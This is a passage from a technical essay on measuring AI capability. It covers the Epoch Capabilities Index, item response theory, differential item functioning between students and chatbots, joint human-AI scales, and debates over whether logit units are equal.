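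The other checks mostly concern the middle of the scale. In cross-validation, the typical error on held-out scores was about ten percentage points, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did about as well as the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also refitted the scale to 100 random selections of benchmarks. Across these refits, the median rate of improvement for the best models was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the full data, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

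They also tested whether AI companies had inflated their models' estimated capabilities by optimising for particular benchmarks. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results companies had publicised than on others, a difference equal to about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so this is not clear evidence of inflation.

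A single capability number predicts scores on some benchmarks poorly. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. So if the hardest benchmarks test a narrow skill, their estimated difficulty depends partly on which companies' models have attempted them.

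Ho and colleagues also tried using the index to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate of improvement within two or three months when all models accelerated. But it also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. They recommend treating an alarm only as a reason to investigate further. The simulations they describe included only scores between 5% and 95%, which leaves out the almost unsolved benchmarks that make the top of the scale uncertain.

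In the real data, the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, just short of the doubling that would have triggered an alarm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later estimated a 90% acceleration from the same month. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration from October 2024. Since METR uses its own tasks, the two results together are better evidence of an acceleration than the index alone.

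### The index in late 2026

The index has grown only slightly, to 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted before either model came out, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore at the top of the interval, though Epoch AI cautions that it is only one data point.

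A record score on the index does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The uncertainty grows towards the top of the scale. GPT-5 has no error range because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150. In the September data, the 90% interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (which scored 149.6), 5.1 for GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5 (162.5). This is probably partly because any error in the size of a point accumulates with distance from the two models whose scores are fixed.

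New data can also change the scores of old models, because Epoch AI refits all models and benchmarks together. An earlier version of the index put o3 at about 144, and the September 2026 version put it at 147, although o3 had not changed. The difference equals more than two months of progress at the current rate. Benchmark difficulties come from the same fit, so they can change too.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that such changes can matter even when the ranking barely changes. Zhu built a similar capability scale to measure how fast the price of AI services falls at constant quality. Removing benchmarks that models might have seen in training left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the distances between models enough to shift the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of a 0.73 fall. A stable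 ranking is therefore weak evidence that a scale reliably measures how much harder one benchmark is than another.

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original fitting method with a Bayesian one, which its *Methodology* describes as combining item response theory with Bayesian modelling. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the main advantages are better-justified error ranges and direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

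Extreme scores remain a problem under the new method. A score of 100%, like a score of zero, has no finite log-odds, so an analyst may clip it to a slightly lower value. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the index depends on how this is done. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering require a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field. The general index requires results on four benchmarks but does not restrict the scores.

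Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, using the same method with its internal benchmarks added, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, used an index of this kind in a debate about how to pace AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning.

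oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but AECI values of 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which normally indicates a stronger model, but its AECI was 137, compared with 149 for o3.

Epoch AI scores o3 at 147, while Anthropic scores it at 149. A limit stated in index points would therefore have to specify the benchmarks and the version of the fit. Both versions rate only AI models, so locating the human ceiling on either would require human results on the same benchmarks.

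## Putting people and AI systems on one scale

To locate the human ceiling on a scale fitted to AI systems, researchers need people and AI systems to attempt the same items, and must assume that the items' relative difficulties are the same for both groups. If one problem is two logits harder than another for people, it must also be two logits harder for AI systems. The assumption still holds if AI systems find every item one logit easier, because the fit adds that logit to their estimated ability. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes a joint scale for people and language models as a largely untapped use of IRT.

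### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another at the same overall ability. Write X = 1 for a success, θ for ability and g for the group. The item is free of DIF if, at every θ,

P(X = 1 | θ, g = person) = P(X = 1 | θ, g = AI system)

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general condition, measurement invariance, which holds when people and AI systems of the same ability have the same whole distribution of results. In the Rasch model, an item with DIF has a different difficulty for people than for AI systems. In the 2PL, its discrimination can also differ, so it might favour people at low ability and AI systems at high ability.

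A hypothetical two-item test shows how this can go wrong. For people, a diagram question has a difficulty of 0 and a long calculation has a difficulty of 2. For AI systems, the difficulties are reversed. Four solvers each attempt one of the items many times and succeed half the time. An analyst then uses the human difficulties to place all four on the scale.

| Solver | Item attempted | Position on the human scale | Predicted success on the other item | Actual success on the other item |
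|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | Diagram | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Person B | Calculation | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| System S | Diagram | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| System T | Calculation | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The analyst correctly ranks person B above person A, but wrongly ranks system T above system S, although S is better at both items. If all four had attempted both items, the Rasch model would have ranked them by their total successes and put both pairs in the right order. DIF is therefore most likely to distort a ranking when different solvers attempt different items, as people and AI systems often do.

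The results don't show which of the two items has DIF. If the analyst lines up the two groups' scales on the diagram, the calculation looks four logits too easy for AI systems; lining them up on the calculation instead makes the diagram look four logits too hard. A test for DIF therefore needs anchor items that the analyst assumes are free of it. Dhar and colleagues anchored their test for DIF between languages on the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least from language to language, which works only if those items really are stable.

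### The same questions for students and chatbots

In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) compared chatbots with people on two multiple-choice tests, a chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and part of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took each test 20 times. On both tests, the chatbots got the harder of two questions right and the easier one wrong significantly more often than people did. The chatbots also differed from one another on most of the study's measures, so even giving a question a single difficulty for all AI systems is a simplification.

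Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, added three newer chatbots and tested each question for DIF. They used the number of other questions a test-taker got right, R, as a stand-in for ability, and fitted

ln(odds of success) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. The coefficient β₂ measures an advantage that is the same at every ability, and β₃ measures how the advantage changes with ability. They flagged a question if the group terms were statistically significant and improved the fit by a set amount. This flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions. The table shows four of the flagged chemistry questions.

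| Question | What it involves | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Interpreting a partial diagram of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | Seeing what "measured under the same conditions" implies about gas volumes | 78% | 37% |
| 17 | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | Assigning oxidation states | 37% | 80% |

Judging by these success rates, question 19 was about 2.9 logits harder than question 6 for the students but about 1.5 logits easier for the chatbots. The two groups had similar average scores on the whole test, 71% and 76%, but the correlation between their success rates on the 22 questions was −0.07. With so few questions, the data are still compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.35.

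To look for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly drawn people 50 times. In these runs, the regression never flagged an entrance-exam question. It flagged three chemistry questions more than 10% of the time, and all three separated strong students from weak ones poorly. One of the three was among the ten originally flagged, so the other nine flags are more trustworthy. An older method, which compares the groups within bands of similar scores, raised many more false alarms. On all 20 questions that both methods flagged, their published results conflict about which group had the advantage. The regression's labels match the raw success rates in the table, so the older method's labels are probably reversed.

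The 120 chatbot responses come from only six chatbots, and repeated runs of one chatbot share its peculiarities. Randomly drawn people don't share peculiarities in this way, so the 50 control runs could not reveal false alarms from this cause. The size of the gaps on individual questions is better evidence of DIF than the number of flags. Newer systems may have different gaps, particularly on diagrams.

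Trivial causes can produce several logits of differential item functioning (DIF). *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that 87% of students answered one physics question correctly, while GPT-5.2 got it wrong in 97% of runs, a gap of 5.4 logits. The cause was a quirk in the English translation that GPT-5.2 received.

Other comparisons also find weak agreement. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the probability that language models gave to the correct answer with the share of people who chose it. The correlations were highest on a set of intermediate-level reading questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between fitted difficulty and human measures on most of their datasets. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees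 for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), which discusses using language models in place of students to calibrate tests, reports that models reproduce the order of item difficulties better than their actual values. In one example, the typical error was 1.90 on items whose difficulties ran only from −2 to 2. A joint scale can correct for only the part of such an error that is the same for every item.

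An item can show DIF without being faulty. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF between groups of school pupils from the text of 42,180 test items. Many of the words they linked to DIF belonged to minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. In such cases, the groups may be good at different parts of the subject, and a statistical model with several abilities can describe them better than one with a single ability.

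### Human groups on a single index

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, March 2026) adds human groups to the benchmark data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lab took human scores from published studies and treated each group as another AI model. The results are on the original capability scale, where GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, had a capability of 2.81.

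| Group of people | Capability on the index's original scale |
|---|---|
| Top performer | 4.53 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Average human | 0.55 |

The lab got this plausible order only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, including tests of common sense and abstract puzzles. With all 38, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science benchmarks, while average people had mostly taken benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. AI results largely determined the difficulty estimates, so the benchmarks that average people took were rated as hard, and their ability was overestimated. This is the reverse of the mistake in the two-item example, because here people were placed on a scale that suits AI systems. When the lab filled in some of the missing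 human scores with its own estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, whose estimate was still too high.

Removing the benchmarks on which people and AI systems differ most also removes much of the evidence against a shared scale, so the neat order in the table is weak evidence for one.

The human data are also sparse, with two to four scores for most groups. The top performer's estimate comes from two scores of 90%, one from a top player on GeoBench, the image benchmark, and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The "top performer" therefore combines two people with very different skills. The lab's forecast that AI models would reach this level by October 2027 depends on that combined estimate.

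### Models with several abilities

Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, fitted a joint model with five abilities to the answers of 155 quiz players and about 70 AI systems. Each of the 3,042 items consists of one or more clues to the same answer. For solver i and item j, their model is

ln(odds of success) = Σ r_jk (s_ik − d_jk)

where the sum runs over the five skills. Here s_ik is the solver's ability in skill k, d_jk is the item's difficulty in that skill, and r_jk is the skill's share of what the item requires. The shares add up to 1.

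Suppose only two skills matter and an item has a difficulty of 1 in both. A person has abilities of 2 and 0, and an AI system has abilities of 0 and 2. If the first skill has a share of 80%, the person's log-odds are 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, or a 65% chance, and the AI system has a 35% chance. If the shares are reversed, the person has a 35% chance and the AI system has a 65% chance. A single-scale model would have to treat this reversal as DIF, while a multidimensional model attributes it to different skill profiles. However, in a multidimensional model an item no longer has one difficulty that applies to every solver.

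Gor and colleagues found that people did best on questions with indirect clues, such as descriptions of fictional characters without names, while the largest language models did best on questions about historical events. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so they combined players into 20 artificial solvers, some of which answered by majority vote among up to 15 players. They also assumed that a player who was right after one clue would have been right after every later clue. Both steps make the human results more orderly than the raw data. The questions had been public since 2011, so AI systems may have seen some of them in training.

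In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a second fit, with four abilities and nine human tiers as test-takers. As in the index, each item is a whole benchmark. The predicted score is

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d)

where c is the score from guessing, σ is the logistic curve, d is the benchmark's difficulty and the weights w show how much each ability counts. This form lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. A version in which a benchmark needs all its skills at once would not converge.

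The table of solvers and benchmarks was only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and weights explained these scores equally well, and repeated runs of the fit settled on two different sets of axes. The lab therefore added two assumptions:

- Higher human tiers are at least as good as lower ones on every skill. For example, domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The size of each gap is left to the data, and some pairs, such as top performers and expert committees, have no imposed order.
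- Each new release in a family of AI models probably improves on the last, with larger gains after longer gaps. The data can override this assumption.

When only the order of the human tiers was assumed, the runs still split between two sets of axes, but adding the assumption about model families made them all give the same set. The final model predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. It also outperformed a four-ability model without the assumptions, by a smaller margin that came almost entirely from the assumption about model families. Adding only the order of the human tiers barely changed the accuracy of the predictions, so the scores are compatible with that order but provide little evidence for it.

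| Skill | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and everyday knowledge | Below people, but no recent model took the defining tests |

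Direct comparisons support the result for science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists scored 81% and the best model 95%. On a set of chemistry questions, the scores were 43% and 81%. But these tests reward broad recall, which favours a system trained on every field over a specialist in one.

The experts' lead on abstract puzzles is much less certain. No expert tier has a score on the three benchmarks that define this skill, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, so their position depends heavily on assuming that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists, who scored 98% on ARC-AGI.

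Four of the ten runs also fit the scores as well as the others but put the human tiers in different places. On agentic tasks, they placed the nine tiers an average of 2.7 units lower, so AI models would soon pass all of them. On abstract puzzles, they placed the tiers 0.7 units higher, which leaves the best models below the average person. The current data are therefore not enough to determine whether AI models have passed the average person on these puzzles.

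### Above the human ceiling

All of these checks need items that people sometimes solve. No one solves items above the human ceiling, and ruling out even a 1% chance of success on one of them would take about 300 independent failures by leading experts. Researchers can therefore test whether items have the same relative difficulty for people and AI systems only below the ceiling, and have to assume that they do above it.

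Without that assumption, the ceiling is not a single point on a scale fitted to AI systems. Suppose an item's difficulty for people equals its difficulty for AI systems plus a normally distributed deviation with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two logits. Then 16% of items two logits above the ceiling's average position would be within human reach, and 16% of items two logits below it would be out of reach.

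The items hardest for AI systems would tend to be less extreme in their difficulty for people. If difficulty for AI systems and difficulty for people followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.5, an item three standard deviations harder than average for AI systems would be, on average, only 1.5 standard deviations harder than average for people.

Romero and colleagues argue that people's errors and AI systems' errors are correlated, if researchers find a good measure of difficulty. They cite work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where success falls along a logistic curve as the problems get harder, and METR's finding that AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The argument is strongest for problems of the same kind. A longer calculation gives any solver more chances to make a mistake, so a 500-step calculation should be harder than a 100-step one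 for both people and AI systems, even if no person could finish either.

But even if problems have the same order of difficulty for people and AI systems, the gaps in difficulty between them can differ. Suppose a person makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps and an AI system on 0.1%. The person finishes the 100-step calculation 37% of the time and the 500-step one 0.7% of the time, a difference of 4.5 logits. The AI system finishes them 90% and 61% of the time, a difference of 1.8 logits. An estimate based on the AI system's results would greatly understate how much harder the longer calculation is for the person.

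Comparing different kinds of problem is riskier still, because human success falls at different rates as the judged level of each demand rises. Romero and colleagues estimated that one more level cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32 for the volume of work and about 5 for knowledge, but hardly changes it for comprehension. These figures rest on language-model estimates of human success. When Romero and colleagues checked those estimates against known results, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning tests and 12 to 16 on international school tests.

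Sühr and colleagues argue that a test calibrated on one population need not measure the same trait in another, and that anyone who assumes it does bears the burden of proof. If invariance fails, they argue, either the test is flawed or the trait differs between the groups. The testing procedure can also matter, and people and AI systems nearly always work under different conditions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found systematic shifts in estimated ability between two ways of giving models the same set of exam questions.

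The assumption may also hold less well towards the top of the scale. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* cites a 2024 study by He-Yueya and colleagues in which smaller models sometimes matched human response patterns better than larger ones. Above the human ceiling, nearly all the successes come from the strongest models. Items that people fail and an AI system solves are also more likely than most to have DIF in the AI system's favour.

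The evidence therefore supports assuming that similar problems of different length or complexity have the same order of difficulty for people and AI systems. It gives much less support to assuming a shared order across different kinds of problem, or to assuming that gaps in difficulty estimated from AI systems are the same for people.

Researchers could test the assumption by treating non-specialists' ability as if it were the human limit. They would choose questions that non-specialists cannot answer, estimate each question's difficulty from AI results alone, and compare the estimates with specialists' success rates. GPQA Diamond would be a candidate, since skilled people working outside their own field score 22%, no better than guessing among four options. If agreement weakened as questions got further beyond non-specialists' ability, the estimates would probably also become less reliable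 as questions got further beyond specialists' ability. Strong agreement would be encouraging, but it would support the assumption only for questions that specialists can answer and non-specialists cannot.

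## Where the equal units of a logistic scale come from

Knowing that one problem beyond human ability is two logits harder than another is useful only if two logits mean the same at that level as they do lower on the scale. Anyone who draws a trend line through abilities or Elo ratings assumes something similar. But the data contain only successes and failures, so the equal units have to come from an argument about how to interpret the data.

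### The case for logits

In the Rasch model, a logit is a constant unit in at least one sense, because gaining one logit of ability multiplies a solver's odds of success by 2.72 on every item, whatever the solver's starting point. Comparisons between two solvers also come out the same on any set of items. A stronger argument for equal units comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory that R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. The theory doesn't start from odds or from any particular curve.

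*The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) explains the problem that conjoint measurement solves. Weight has a unit because two lumps of clay pressed together weigh as much as the two lumps separately. Two people's abilities can't be added this way, so some psychologists concluded that ability could only be ordered. Luce and Tukey showed that measurement doesn't require adding objects together when two factors, such as ability and difficulty, jointly determine an outcome, such as the success rate. A step in ability can then be measured by the step in difficulty that offsets it.

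In the worked example with solvers P, Q and R, P succeeds on item 1 as often as Q succeeds on item 2 (50%), so the step from item 1 to item 2 offsets the step from P to Q. P also succeeds on item 2 as often as Q succeeds on item 3 (25%), so the step from item 2 to item 3 offsets the same step. The two steps in difficulty must therefore be equal. This reasoning uses only ties between success rates, so it would still work if we replaced the percentages with any other numbers in the same order.

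Only some tables of success rates allow such a scale. One requirement is that, ranked by success rate, the solvers are in the same order on every item and the items are in the same order for every solver. The hypothetical table below meets this requirement.

| Solver | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Strong | 50% | 70% | 90% |

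The table fails a further requirement, double cancellation. The weak solver does better on the medium item than the middle solver does on the hard one (30% against 20%), so the step from hard to medium is larger than the step from weak to middle. The middle solver does better on the easy item than the strong solver does on the medium one (80% against 70%), so the step from medium to easy is larger than the step from middle to strong. The two steps in difficulty should then add up to more than the two steps in ability, and the weak solver should do better on the easy item than the strong solver does on the hard one. The weak solver does worse, at 40% against 50%. Therefore no curve, logistic or otherwise, can turn these percentages into ability minus difficulty.

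Longer chains of comparisons give triple cancellation and an endless series of higher conditions. If they all hold, and there are enough solvers and items to fill the gaps, order alone determines the additive scale except for its zero and unit, which makes it an interval scale. In a small table, order only narrows the range of possible distances.

Perline and colleagues checked double cancellation in two data sets. One covered nine yes-or-no items about the records and plans of 490 released convicts, and the other was an intelligence test of 1,094 Danish military recruits that Rasch had analysed. People can't attempt an item afresh many times, so the researchers grouped those with the same total score and used each group's success rate. In the more demanding direction of the double cancellation test, 24% of the testable combinations in the convict data and 11% in the recruit data violated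 the condition. An earlier study of other data had found violation rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. Sampling error would cause some violations even if the Rasch model were true, but Perline and colleagues could not calculate how many.

They also ran a program that searches for the order-preserving transformation that makes the data most nearly additive. Its estimates of ability and difficulty correlated with the Rasch estimates at 0.985 or higher in both data sets, so the logistic curve was close to the best available. But the correlations were just as high for the convict data, which fitted poorly, since two methods that impose an additive scale can agree even when the data don't support one.

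AI systems allow a more direct test, because researchers can run each system on each item many times. Detecting small violations would take a lot of runs, because even with 32 per item, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, lists statistical methods for applying the theory to real data.

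### The same predictions on a stretched scale

Suppose we replace every ability θ with θ* = exp(θ) and every difficulty b with b* = exp(b). The Rasch equation becomes

P(success) = θ* / (θ* + b*)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the item as the opponent. Every predicted success rate stays the same, but the distances between solvers change.

| Solver | θ | θ* | Chance of success on an item with b = 1 |
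|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| L | 1 | 2.7 | 50% |
| M | 2 | 7.4 | 73% |

On the first scale, L is halfway between K and M, while on the second, the gap between L and M is 2.7 times the gap between K and L. No record of successes and failures could be evidence for one scale over the other. A system that gains one logit a year improves steadily on the first scale and exponentially on the second. *The Five 'S's to Rasch Measurement*, an introduction to the model, treats switching between the two forms as trivial because the relationships among items and students stay the same. Switching does leave the predictions unchanged, but it can make equal gaps unequal.

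The same change of scale works with any increasing function, as long as the analyst changes the items' curves to match. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (published in *Psychometrika* in 1975), found that harder items tended to have higher discrimination in six sets of test data, and removed this pattern by transforming the ability scale. Stretching the upper part of a scale makes the curves there less steep, so whether hard items discriminate better than easy ones depends on the scale. On the θ scale, the curves of Rasch items with b = 0 and b = 2 are equally steep at their midpoints, but on the θ* scale the second is only about a seventh as steep as the first.

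Lord's argument still leaves some scales better than others. If the cancellation conditions hold, the results themselves show that the steps from K to L and from L to M offset the same step in difficulty. These steps are equal differences on the θ scale and equal ratios on the θ* scale. Most other transformations, such as cubing every ability, would produce neither. Conjoint measurement narrows the choice considerably, but it can't determine whether matching steps should count as equal amounts or equal multiples. The same AI progress can therefore be a straight line on the θ scale and an exponential on the θ* scale.

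### Whether ability is a quantity at all

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, makes the more basic objection that psychometricians assume ability has the structure of a quantity and hardly ever test that assumption. When a statistical model fits badly, they typically discard the items responsible, and by discarding enough they could find items to fit almost any model. Michell accepts that comparisons like those in the double cancellation table could provide evidence. The informative comparisons are between a weaker solver on an easier item and a stronger solver on a harder one, because the order of the solvers and items already determines the others.

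Michell also describes a paradox in which removing all error from a test would eliminate the measurement, whereas in other sciences better observations make measurements more precise. Without error, solvers above an item's threshold would always succeed and solvers below it would always fail. The results would form a Guttman scale, which has an order but no distances.

AutoformBench comes close to this situation, because repeated runs nearly always gave the same result and the estimated gap between its two best models depends on a single task. Language models choose their words partly at random, and operators can reduce that randomness. This would tend to push success rates towards 0% or 100% and widen the gaps in logits, without necessarily making the model more capable. That weakens one reply to Michell, which is that variation between runs is part of how a language model works and so isn't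 measurement error.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh's *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004) responds to an earlier version of Michell's critique. They point out that researchers routinely test IRT models and often reject them. Each test covers several assumptions at once, including that the trait is quantitative, that the items measure a single ability and that the curve has a particular shape, but scientists rarely test any hypothesis in isolation. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also argue that a real quantity need not produce additive results. For example, an item might still measure ability even if it leads very able people to look for a more complicated answer than the intended one. In a rejoinder, Michell objected that claims of measurement then depend entirely on the form the model assumes for error.

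Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that a bad fit counts against the whole set of assumptions. A good fit gives less support to equal units, because the θ and θ* versions of the Rasch model fit equally well. Michell wants to choose between them using a theory that explains why one item requires, say, twice as much ability as another.

Long calculations come close to having such a theory. If a solver makes a fatal mistake with the same probability r at each of n steps, then P = (1 − r)^n, and

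ln(−ln P) = ln n + ln(−ln(1 − r))

The first term depends only on the item and the second only on the solver, so the scale is additive, but the curve is not logistic. Going from 100 steps to 500 adds ln 5, or 1.6 units, for every solver. In logits, the same change is 4.5 for a person who errs on 1% of steps and 1.8 for an AI system that errs on 0.1%. The difficulty of these calculations can therefore be measured in equal units, but not in logits. Length also gives them a natural ratio scale, since a 500-step calculation is five times as long as a 100-step one.

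*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) takes its unit from the theory of computation. Each item is a sequence whose rule the solver has to infer. Its difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, which is higher for descriptions to which a reference language model assigns a low probability, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to carry out the rule. Each additional bit doubles an upper bound on the effort of searching for the rule. Across twelve AI models, performance had a rank correlation of −0.79 with difficulty in bits.

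The meaning of a bit, unlike that of a logit, doesn't depend on who succeeds, so an item can have a difficulty in bits before any system solves it. But the number depends on the reference model, and solvers may find a rule by a much shorter route than the search. An analyst still has to choose between equal differences and equal ratios, because they could report the search effort itself instead of its logarithm.

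### What remains when discriminations differ

The argument from conjoint measurement applies to the Rasch model, but many AI studies use the 2PL. In the 2PL, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e^a, where a is the item's discrimination. This factor is 7.4 when a is 2 and 1.6 when a is 0.5. The table shows the log-odds for items X and Y, whose curves crossed in the earlier 2PL example.

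| Solver's ability θ | Log-odds on X (a = 2, b = 1) | Log-odds on Y (a = 0.5, b = 0) | How much harder X is than Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 logits |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 logits |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 logit (X is easier) |

The solver at θ = 1 is halfway between the other two on both items, so the spacing of abilities is still consistent from item to item if log-odds are the right measure. But although X's difficulty b is one unit higher than Y's, the difference in log-odds between the two items varies from solver to solver. That variation matters more for comparing problems than for comparing AI models.

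Discrimination also affects which solver gets the higher score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, note that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability scores in IRT if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. More broadly, they argue that ability in IRT is a parameter of a chosen statistical model, so changing the model changes what "capability" means.

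Mokken scaling, which dates from 1971, doesn't require choosing a curve. As Michell describes it, each item's success rate must rise with ability, and the curves of different items must not cross. An analyst can then put solvers and items in order but can't measure the distances between them. X and Y would fail because their curves cross. The percentages that failed double cancellation would pass, because both the solvers and the items in that table have a consistent order. Mokken scaling can divide a benchmark into an easier and a harder half, but it can't show how much harder the second half is.

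### The dispute over AI indices

In the FAQ for its capabilities index, Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points, but it treats changes in the trend's slope as signs of faster or slower progress.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, replies that the size of the intervals depends on which curve is chosen. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the benchmark scores about as well as the logistic curve. On the straight line, a rise in score from 50% to 60% represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 85% to 95%. On the logistic curve, the second gain is about three times the first.

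Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall picture, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. The more serious problem is that the method requires every benchmark to have a curve of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. This is only a convention when there is one benchmark, because any rising curve can be given that shape by choosing a suitable scale. It becomes a substantive claim when the same scale has to work for dozens of benchmarks, and Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all satisfy it. Without this assumption, the analyst is left with something like Mokken scaling, which gives an order but not equal units.

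Lewis also argues that benchmark designers aim for tests that separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. This might help explain the apparent acceleration in 2024, but the fit might have accounted for the steeper slopes correctly. Lewis calls the analysis far from conclusive.

The apparent size of a gain in METR's time horizons depends on the scale. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, Opus 4.6's gain is larger than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, or six or seven index points at Epoch AI's rate of five points per doubling.

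One commenter on the essay wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. Another argued that the index and the time horizons express the same thing in different units, since linear progress in Elo points is exponential progress in Bradley–Terry strength. The algebra is correct, and θ and θ* are related in the same way. This removes the apparent contradiction between the two graphs but doesn't show which of them, if either, is proportional to capability. A third commenter pointed out that temperature scales were also hard to establish, because thermometers based on different physical effects agree at their calibration points but can disagree elsewhere. Lewis makes a similar comparison and notes that physicists eventually had a theory of heat to settle the matter.

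Another reader asked for a test, such as refitting the index with several different curves to see whether the acceleration remains. Lewis expects it would. Mathematics partly supports this expectation, because a smooth change of scale can bend a steady trend gradually but can't put a sharp corner in it. However, a change in the benchmarks could produce a corner, and a corner and a gradual bend may be indistinguishable in noisy data.

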